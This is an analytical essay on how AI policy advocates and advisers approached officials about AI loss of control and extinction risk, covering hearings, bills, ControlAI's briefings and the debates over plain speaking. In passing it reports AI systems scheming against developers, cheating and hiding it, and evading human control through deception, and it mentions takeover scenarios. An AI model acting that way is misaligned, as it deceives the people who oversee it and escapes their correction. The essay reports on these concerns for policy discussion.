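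They also show that the old habits survived. Orpheus helped draft the extinction statement, but in the meetings seldom emphasized loss of control, superintelligence or self-improving AI. These were part of a longer list of dangers and rarely the main point. Orpheus didn't hide them but later wished they had been more prominent, and partly blamed a culture in the field that seemed to "disincentivize me and my peers from being direct". Even so, Orpheus thought that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct.

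### Why a silence can end suddenly

If so many people were worried, a threshold model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 could explain why they stayed quiet for years and then spoke within weeks of each other. In the model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have done so, and that number differs from person to person. Granovetter's main example was a riot. In a crowd of 100, one person will start a riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one rioter had needed two instead, the riot would have stopped with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

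The economist Timur Kuran argued that people often misstate their opinions under social pressure, which he called preference falsification. Each person then sees a crowd that appears content and underestimates how many others are hiding the same view. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

This could apply to Washington. In an invented example, ten advisers all fear losing control of AI. Adviser 1 will say so to officials once one respected person has, adviser 2 once two have, and so on up to adviser 10, who needs ten.

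1. At first nobody speaks, because nobody is willing to go first. An outsider might reasonably conclude that none of them is worried.
2. A famous scientist speaks. That is enough for adviser 1, which makes two speakers and is enough for adviser 2. Eventually all ten have spoken.
3. Now suppose that adviser 2 had needed three speakers instead of two. The scientist and adviser 1 speak, and everyone else waits. Nine advisers remain silent, although their fears are the same as before.
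4. An organizer can still rescue the second group with a joint statement. If all ten advisers publish their names on the same day, each of them has the scientist and nine colleagues for company, which satisfies even adviser 10.

The Center for AI Safety's statement fits step 4 quite well, because nobody who signed it had to be the only eminent person warning of extinction. The model also implies that the change began before the statement, since the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and Hinton's resignation had already added speakers. By late May, many of those who signed may have needed little encouragement.

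This is only one explanation, and it is incomplete. GPT-4 gave people a new reason to worry, so some changed their beliefs as well as their willingness to talk. The model also treats speaking as a yes-or-no choice, but Orpheus could endorse a public warning about extinction and still brief staffers mostly on global security. The statement's most important signatories were scientists and company heads, who had less to fear from a skeptical Senate aide than a 26-year-old fellow did. Their example made the subject safer for advisers in Washington, who still had to decide whether to raise it.

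A proper test of the model would require knowing what people privately believed before March 2023. Yudkowsky's remark about researchers who spoke more freely in private is suggestive, but dated, confidential surveys of AI policy staff would be much better evidence.

### Whether talk of extinction crowded out other harms

By June 2023, critics had a different complaint, that talking openly about extinction was doing harm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said a "ghost story" was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that calling hypothetical existential harms more important would shift money and "legislative attention" away from people AI was already hurting. If they were right, advisers had a reason for caution unrelated to their own credibility.

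Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, traced much of this quarrel to a disagreement about facts. People who worry about extinction generally think it will eventually be possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Many critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, and that any money or time spent on the problem is therefore wasted. But the paper also found a good deal of agreement between the two sides, who support many of the same regulations and both distrust technology companies.

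A harsher version of the complaint is that the companies planned the diversion. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them to cigarette makers, who avoided regulation by asking for more research. It argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to make present harms look small and to suggest that only they can handle such a powerful technology. Kayser-Bril notes that executives such as Elon Musk called for a pause in March 2023 but that none of them paused. He also points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's wording that September and praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later.

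The Obama administration's 2016 report described a scenario in which humans might end up extinct, though it advised against basing policy on it. Kayser-Bril is therefore wrong to write that US government documents, "e.g. from 2016", never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The theory also fits Altman's testimony badly. If he had wanted to distract senators from ordinary harms with talk of extinction, Blumenthal gave him a clear chance to do so, but he talked about jobs. The industry was not united either. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, complained in November 2023 that speculative predictions were crowding out more immediate problems. The head of Cohere, another AI company, called long debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time".

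Extinction talk may still have been useful to some companies. Altman asked the Senate to require licenses, which a large company can obtain more easily than a small one. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so an official who hears one from a chief executive has good reason to seek a second opinion.

Whether the talk actually drew attention away from other harms is a separate question, and one that people can check. Someone who worked in AI governance, and leaned toward the side worried about extinction, did so at the end of 2023. The results mostly went against the critics:

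| Evidence | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Federal policy | President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive" |
| Congress | Members introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections |
| Google searches | In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had little detectable effect on most related topics. It seemed to reduce interest in copyright and increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League |
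| Grants | The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021 |
| International meetings | At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk |

The grant to the Algorithmic Justice League averages about $443,000 a year, nearly four times the earlier rate. Only the summit supports the critics' view, although its organizers said other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

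The evidence has limits. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so a change of mood in May might not have affected their decisions by August. The search model assumes that nothing else was driving interest in both subjects, which the researcher admitted was unrealistic. And nobody can observe how much attention AI bias would have received in 2023 without the extinction statement. Still, people who claimed that attention to one danger must reduce attention to the other had offered almost no data. Interest in AI as a whole was growing so fast that both subjects could gain.

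### Official language from late 2023 to 2026

Biden's executive order was a modest step toward naming loss of control. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, but listed this third, after help with weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks.

Senators who tried to turn the concern into law often dropped that third item. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for federal oversight of "extreme" AI risks. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from people using AI, leaving out what AI might do by itself. Romney had heard testimony on existential risk the previous September, but he may have thought that a bill about weapons had a better chance of passing.

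President Trump's return in January 2025 made even the word "safety" awkward. He revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on discrimination and dangerous models. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing" about it. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it toward risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These changes gave advisers who had begun to talk openly about extinction a reason to go back to avoiding the subject, while those who had always argued from national security could carry on much as before.

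The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still addressed the underlying technical problems, calling for research on how to understand and control AI systems. It used a different name for the subject, as CSET's publications had before 2023.

Members of Congress were meanwhile becoming bolder. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a scene from the *Matrix* films in which the hero fights an army of identical agents. He compared it to misaligned AGI fighting humanity, and announced that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AI to follow human values. A Republican member, Nathaniel Moran, described the risks of AI that automates AI research and the danger of letting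 China develop such AI first.

This account is second-hand and comes from someone who welcomed the change. If it is accurate, people were by then raising fears of losing control of AI and of losing to China in the same hearing, and no one had settled which should come first. Abby Babby concluded that advisers no longer needed to persuade officials that AI was "a big deal" and should concentrate on what to do about it. Orpheus took a similar view in a later comment on the 2023 meetings, and recommended explaining misalignment clearly and backing the explanations with draft legislation.

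A House roundtable on 16 April 2026 shows that lawmakers had become much more willing to raise the risk of extinction, while their advisers had changed unevenly. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. The report also says that Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned that the country would lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

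Beall may have said more than the report includes, but the reported exchange resembles the two Senate hearings of 2023, when Peters asked about AGI and Blumenthal asked about Altman's worst fear. In all three, a lawmaker brought up the most extreme danger, and at least one expert replied with something more familiar. In 2026, however, Crane raised the subject in his own words, without needing a famous quotation or talk of "scary stories." Other members at the table had their own fears, from leaks of government data to a popular revolt over AI.

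The most explicit proposal came that September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, November 2026), the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

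Unlike a testing requirement, a ban of this kind is hard to justify to officials without explaining loss of control.

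## The argument that caution delayed attention to loss of control

Critics of the norm of caution blame it for lost time. If the people who feared loss of control had said so plainly, they argue, officials could have started working on the problem years before 2023. That takes four premises:

1. Plain warnings could have persuaded officials earlier.
2. Safety-motivated researchers were in a position to give those warnings.
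3. Substitute arguments did not bring officials to loss of control by another route.
4. Earlier attention would have led to better policy.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think all four are about 24 percent likely to be true together (0.7⁴). The more modest conclusion that caution delayed attention, for good or ill, doesn't require the claim about better policy, so it would be about 34 percent likely (0.7³).

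### Whether officials would have listened before ChatGPT

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka guessed that the public warnings of spring 2023 could have come at least a year earlier, before ChatGPT. He also saw "a decent chance" that people could have shifted the Overton window around 2015, when Bostrom's book was new and Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were becoming interested. By his account, the field passed up that chance to stay on good terms with AI companies and with officials who would have found the subject weird. The warnings came after FTX collapsed and people stopped deferring to those who favored caution.

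He also considered the explanation that attention to loss of control depended entirely on ChatGPT and GPT-4, but leaned against it because of the interest in 2015. Jimenez was not convinced that people could have spoken loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the blowback they feared. She had heard second-hand of at least one congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up existential risk.

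FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, November 2022, so the timing of the warnings can't show which account is right. The best evidence would be dated notes from briefings, from 2015 until that month, in which an adviser plainly explained loss of control to an official with no prior interest in it. The ChatGPT account is probably right if most of those officials changed the subject, and Habryka is probably right if most asked for a second meeting.

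The surviving evidence from those years is fragmentary. The White House in 2016 and JASON in 2017 both set the danger aside. But five months before ChatGPT, Senators Portman and Peters wrote a bill that mentioned human extinction and covered AI among other subjects. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a commenter from the Center for AI Safety recalled a rich person's party in 2022, before ChatGPT, where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. The commenter took this as a sign that attitudes might change and gave up a good deal of technical work that year to prepare.

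These fragments make "a year earlier" more plausible than 2015. Habryka's example from 2015 is about technology billionaires and the founder of an AI company, who were not the people an adviser in Washington had to convince. An official who heard the warning then would also have had much less reason to believe it:

| Date | Well-known people an adviser could cite | What an official could have seen AI do |
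|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Musk, Gates, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell | Beat a champion at Go |
| Mid-2022 | The same people and Henry Kissinger | Write passable text and make pictures from a description |
| 2025 | Also Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hold a conversation, draft a speech and, in experiments, scheme against its developers |

Eminent researchers could influence a senator quickly. In May 2023, Richard Blumenthal took Altman's old warning about human existence to be about jobs. By late July, at a hearing with Russell, Bengio and Amodei, he was speaking of "potentially even human extinction", according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. But nobody could have assembled quite that list of names in 2016, when Hinton, for one, still thought the danger was decades away.

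### Briefings and endorsements since 2024

ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has run the largest test of plain speaking so far, mostly in the United Kingdom. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the early part, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025, when García Martínez briefed more than 70 lawmakers, usually with one colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons and a similar share in the House of Lords. The rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and relied heavily on unsolicited emails. Each briefing took about 45 minutes and ended with a request to support a public statement, which one lawmaker in three agreed to do.

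Staffers and MPs who saw the statement beforehand all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. She reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and more than 100 lawmakers had signed. By 5 May, 125 had signed. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza calculated that 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment discloses that lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

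The 48.5 percent figure covers people who had agreed to a meeting about AI. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) states that the campaign began by approaching every UK lawmaker, and the 125 who signed are about 9 percent of them. Many of the others may have been too busy to reply, so the share that a briefing could persuade is probably between those two figures.

Endorsing the statement also commits a lawmaker to less than it may seem to. Its opening sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which a lawmaker can endorse without being sure that they are right. It then calls superintelligent AI a danger to "national and global security" and asks for binding regulation. Fortune (2026) described the campaign as an effort to get the government to recognize a security threat. Even an organization that prides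 itself on bluntness uses the language of security alongside that of extinction.

If García Martínez told lawmakers on her own authority that AI might cause extinction, they asked how, and the burden of proof fell on her. So she showed them the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and let them read the list of signatories, which an adviser in 2019 could not have done because no such list existed. She also said that harms such as deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress had made lawmakers more receptive.

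One of her observations supports Habryka's argument. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because each had to take the risk alone. Once she had 40 or 50, lawmakers began introducing her to their colleagues. If officials in Washington behaved similarly, someone who spoke plainly in 2019 and got six refusals might have concluded that this approach could never work, even though a successful campaign would have started the same way.

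The American results are harder to judge because no success rate has been published for the briefings. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour reported in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the equivalent of about one employee had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. lgonza gave the same totals but said they covered about nine months. On the page about its US work, ControlAI advertises more than 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025 but gives no number of supporters.

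In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which MIRI published in 2025, Nate Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky had asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares had expected much less, and he took this as a sign that people are ready to hear the danger stated bluntly.

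Soares acknowledged that unsolicited emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and that most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He said some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly. The sample was also so small that, even if Soares had picked the seven people at random, the true share of such people willing to give strong praise could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent.

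The endorsements Soares published came from people who had left government and no longer had to worry about a superior's reaction. They varied in what they endorsed. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to President Obama, found a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, said the authors had raised a very serious issue. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, was skeptical that current AI development would lead to extinction but still wanted precautions.

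None of this can show when officials became ready to listen. Plain speaking should have worked in 2025 whether they had been open to the subject since 2015 or only since ChatGPT. A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047, the California AI bill, similarly argued that success in 2025 does not imply success in 2023. Another critic, in the comments, thought the Overton window had moved "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares's reply also relied on events after ChatGPT's release. He said that congressional staffers had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it had done at least as much as better capabilities to move the window. He also credited the blunt people who had been taking those stories to Congress.

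Soares had another reason to distrust earlier failures. He thinks officials notice embarrassment, so someone who raises extinction while signaling that it is a shameful, wacky idea has not properly tested whether officials will listen. This is plausible, and it might apply to the office that Jimenez heard about. But it could also excuse any failure, since a critic can always say that the speaker seemed embarrassed. People who wanted more openness also disagreed about how to raise their concerns. One commenter, who thought people should state their concerns plainly, was annoyed when speakers treated a contentious claim as obvious. He preferred to tell listeners which parts he expected them to find hard to accept.

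The later tests do cast doubt on insiders' forecasts. People who worked in the British Parliament wrongly predicted that nobody would sign, and the endorsements surprised the SB 1047 drafter, who knew politics well. If insiders could be so wrong about 2025, some of the people who predicted ridicule in 2019 may have been wrong too. This is indirect evidence that officials would have listened earlier, but it is about the best available.

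### Two readings of the SB 1047 veto

The drafter and Soares had already drawn opposite lessons from Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of the bill. The drafter thought the veto proved that Soares had been wrong to want a bill explicitly about extinction, since an even weaker version might have passed.

Soares looked instead at how politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China. JD Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares inferred that both men thought the dispute was about an ordinary young industry because the bill's supporters had never persuaded them otherwise. But Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation in general, and politicians who dislike regulation might have said the same about a bill that mentioned extinction in its first paragraph.

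Soares conceded that the veto was consistent with both readings. The two friends were also partly answering different questions. The drafter wanted to know what would have become law. Soares recalled saying at the time that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass, but would help the public conversation more and do more good if it passed. He warned that hindsight might have affected this memory. If the memory is accurate, he and the drafter could both be right.

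A commenter who knew some of the people behind SB 1047 pressed Soares on who would have changed sides if the bill had been stronger. AI companies and venture capitalists had lobbied against the mild version and had probably persuaded Newsom to veto it, and a stronger one would have given them more to attack. Soares named no one, but replied that the bill had done harm as written. He thought that by avoiding the subject of extinction, its supporters had taught everyone who followed the debate that no one could mention it and be taken seriously, and that the bill's annual safety reports were about as strong a remedy as the problem needed.

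Later events support the drafter's view on the narrower question. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator. It mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Soares's claim about the public conversation remains untested, because California never debated the explicit bill he wanted.

### Whether anyone was in a position to warn officials

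Even if officials had been willing to listen, the field needed people who could talk to them. In the 2023 discussion of why the field was so unprepared, one participant pointed out how small it had been and asked what leading members such as Jason Matheny should have done differently. Matheny had co-chaired the task force behind the government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research and then founded CSET. This is a fair defense of his career, but it also shows that at least one person who took these risks seriously had access to senior officials seven years before the extinction statement.

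Others in the discussion attributed this criticism to hindsight. They said that events could have gone in many directions, and that people who prepared for a sudden surge of interest might have prepared for the wrong future. Some had also expected AI to surpass human ability so abruptly that public opinion would hardly matter, so technical work seemed like the only work worth doing.

A participant who ran a volunteer project explaining AI safety to the public was less forgiving. He wrote that the field had many thinkers and few people who got things done, and that the thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged outreach. This supports Habryka's account of requests to stay quiet, though he was describing outreach in general rather than briefings for officials.

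By 2022 this caution was at least partly deliberate. That year a LessWrong post urged more people to leave technical research and work on buying time. The prevailing reply was that people would do outreach badly and that it would then backfire. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, strongly favors outreach but calls this reply probably reasonable given the evidence at the time.

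A shortage of people is a weak excuse for the delay in the later years. Five advocates could offer a briefing to all 535 congressional offices in about 13 months at the slower of the two rates reported for ControlAI's American work, or in six at the faster. ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Open Philanthropy, which gave CSET $55 million in 2019, could have paid for five advocates, though nobody knows how many offices would have answered their emails.

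Supporters of the argument that caution lost time rarely discuss one difficulty with it. If advisers such as Matheny gained their positions partly by being careful, they could not also have risked those positions by speaking plainly from the start. Critics must assume either that Matheny would have had the same access after speaking plainly or that outsiders would have raised the issue instead. ControlAI's experience makes the second assumption seem more plausible than it once did, at least for reaching ordinary legislators. The group has had far less contact with ministers. lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

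A few warnings would probably not have been enough, whoever gave them. Miotti and colleagues say that in most of ControlAI's 300 or so meetings, no one had ever explained extinction risk to the lawmaker, who had also never heard of the 2023 statement. They blame experts for not being consistently open. But newspapers around the world had covered that statement, so their experience also shows how little a single warning achieves, even a prominent one. The CeSIA essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion that researchers have measured, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If persuasion takes years of repetition, caution meant losing the chance to start repeating the message in 2016 or 2019, which is a larger loss than missing one awkward meeting.

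### Which dangers officials came to recognize

Advisers who used substitute arguments could hope that an official who began with terrorists or China would get to loss of control later. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argued that this could make matters worse. It imagined a sequence like this:

1. Advocates persuade officials that AI could help people make biological weapons, and that users can too easily trick AI systems into misbehaving. Officials regulate both.
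2. OpenAI spends $2 billion on making its next model hard to trick. Anthropic develops a way to remove dangerous biology from training data.
3. The models now comply with the law, so the companies go on building more capable ones.
4. Eventually a system starts pursuing goals of its own, and everyone dies a bit later than they would have without the law.

Correcting the law would be difficult. The advocates would have to return to officials who thought the matter closed and explain that there was a much larger danger. The officials would have to forgive the advocates for having worried about it all along without saying so, then persuade every colleague who had voted for the law for its stated reasons. By then the companies would have met their obligations and would resist new ones.

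The post also warned that advocates who use substitute arguments end up speaking outside their expertise. One advocacy group had published a page saying that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. The post's author was not a cybersecurity expert either, but he thought any such expert would reject the story, partly because defenders could use the same AI to fix weaknesses and criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. The group changed the page after he complained. An official who had shown the original to a specialist might have stopped trusting the group on everything else.

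Commenters raised two good objections. Advocates can promote a modest law and also mention extinction. And an imperfect law may get officials used to treating AI as a dangerous industry. One commenter illustrated the second point with invented numbers. If there is an 80 percent chance that AI advances gradually, and a modest strategy works half the time in that case and never otherwise, the strategy has a 40 percent chance of success. A more drastic strategy with a 5 percent chance in every case is much worse. The example shows how much the argument depends on whether there will be time to improve a weak law. The post's author has since added a note that the post no longer fully represents his views.

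By 2026, officials recognized some dangers of advanced AI, especially cyberattacks, much more readily than others. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* identified such attacks as a main reason for congressional interest in AI. The CeSIA essay describes the same pattern in Europe. Its author found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could quickly find and exploit security flaws, helped him interest ministers' advisers in cyberattacks, "but people stopped there". G7 governments prioritized child safety, and their ministerial declaration included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction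 but not loss of control.

People who write to officials also seldom raise loss of control. The CeSIA essay reports a search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. After a reader objected that searching for exact words misses a good deal, the author accepted that about 7 percent raised concerns resembling loss of control. One submission, from around ten organizations that mostly took catastrophic risk seriously, named no specific risk because its authors feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it.

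The simpler explanation for these priorities is that officials respond to harm that has already happened, though one would also expect them if substitute arguments had kept officials' attention on the substitutes. Child safety came first at the G7 even though safety-motivated researchers had never made it their main argument. Cyberattacks would probably have become a priority in 2026 whatever advisers had discussed in 2019.

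The indirect route also has one fairly clear success. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, testified at the June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China. Beall (2025) first said he was grateful for the many headlines about the AI race with China, because they showed that Americans had at least partly woken up to the challenge. Then he told the members, "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two." One was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage. The other, according to TheZvi's summary in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was a race of "humanity against time", in which any country that built superintelligence might lose control of it. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the members showed an awareness at that hearing that "would have been unthinkable just months ago".

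The committee existed because of China, so the competition argument had given Beall an audience. But that argument alone did not lead members to consider loss of control, and Beall had to tell them about the second race himself. TheZvi complained that another witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic, repeatedly held back when he had similar opportunities and emphasized lesser concerns, although much of what he said was helpful.

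According to the CeSIA essay, 40 current members of Congress, or about 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Little suggests that officials had taken up these subjects before 2023. The commission on AI, CSET and the Pentagon gave them plenty of material on accidents and China, but Beall was one of the very few people who openly told them that AI could also lead to loss of control.

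### Whether earlier alarm would have led to better policy

Elon Musk's response to reading about superintelligence is the closest thing to a historical test of early alarm. In 2015 he gave money to the Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT seven years later and set off the commercial race that many safety-motivated researchers had feared. The CeSIA essay mentions a more general version of this worry from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that when advocates raise awareness without concrete proposals, people put their energy into racing and new AI companies. Musk was one very rich man, and a congressional committee would have behaved differently. Still, anyone who wishes that more powerful people had been alarmed in 2015 has to account for how those who were alarmed responded.

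Congress might also have passed bad laws, because advisers had few good proposals before 2023 and frightened legislators would have had to improvise. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but still fears that acting early would lock in a flawed approach. The CeSIA essay answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is around 50 percent, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a clumsy law. That argument is reasonable in 2026 but weaker for 2017, when AI systems were much less capable and a law would have been less urgent and harder to target.

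Earlier alarm could also have divided the parties. Soares himself suspects that SB 1047 helped turn Cruz and Vance against regulating AI and hardened the opposition of leading Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. If one state bill could do that, so could a national campaign about human extinction in 2018. The CeSIA essay dismisses the fear of partisanship, arguing that AI policy is already partisan, but before 2023 it mostly wasn't, so there was more bipartisanship to lose.

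On the other hand, if Congress had wanted to limit AI development in 2018, it would have faced fewer powerful opponents, and they would have had much less money to spend. OpenAI was a small nonprofit in 2018. By 2024 it employed 18 federal lobbyists and Meta employed 65, according to figures that García Martínez quotes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that by February 2026, technology leaders including Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman had put $50 million into a political fund for candidates who favor light regulation.

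Officials who are aware of the risk may still not act on it. In 2025, shortly after Vance had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an AI takeover, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In Britain, ControlAI's supporters have got as far as a private member's bill against superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Miotti and colleagues, who are as confident as anyone in plain speaking, give themselves about a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year. A critic pointed out in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* that they call this estimate mostly "gut feeling".

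The case for earlier attention is stronger if the goal is preparation rather than a ban. The US government did not set up its AI Safety Institute until November 2023. An institute with thirty employees in 2018 would have had few dangerous systems to test and might have spent its first years on questions that turned out not to matter. But its staff would already have thought about loss of control when GPT-4 came out.
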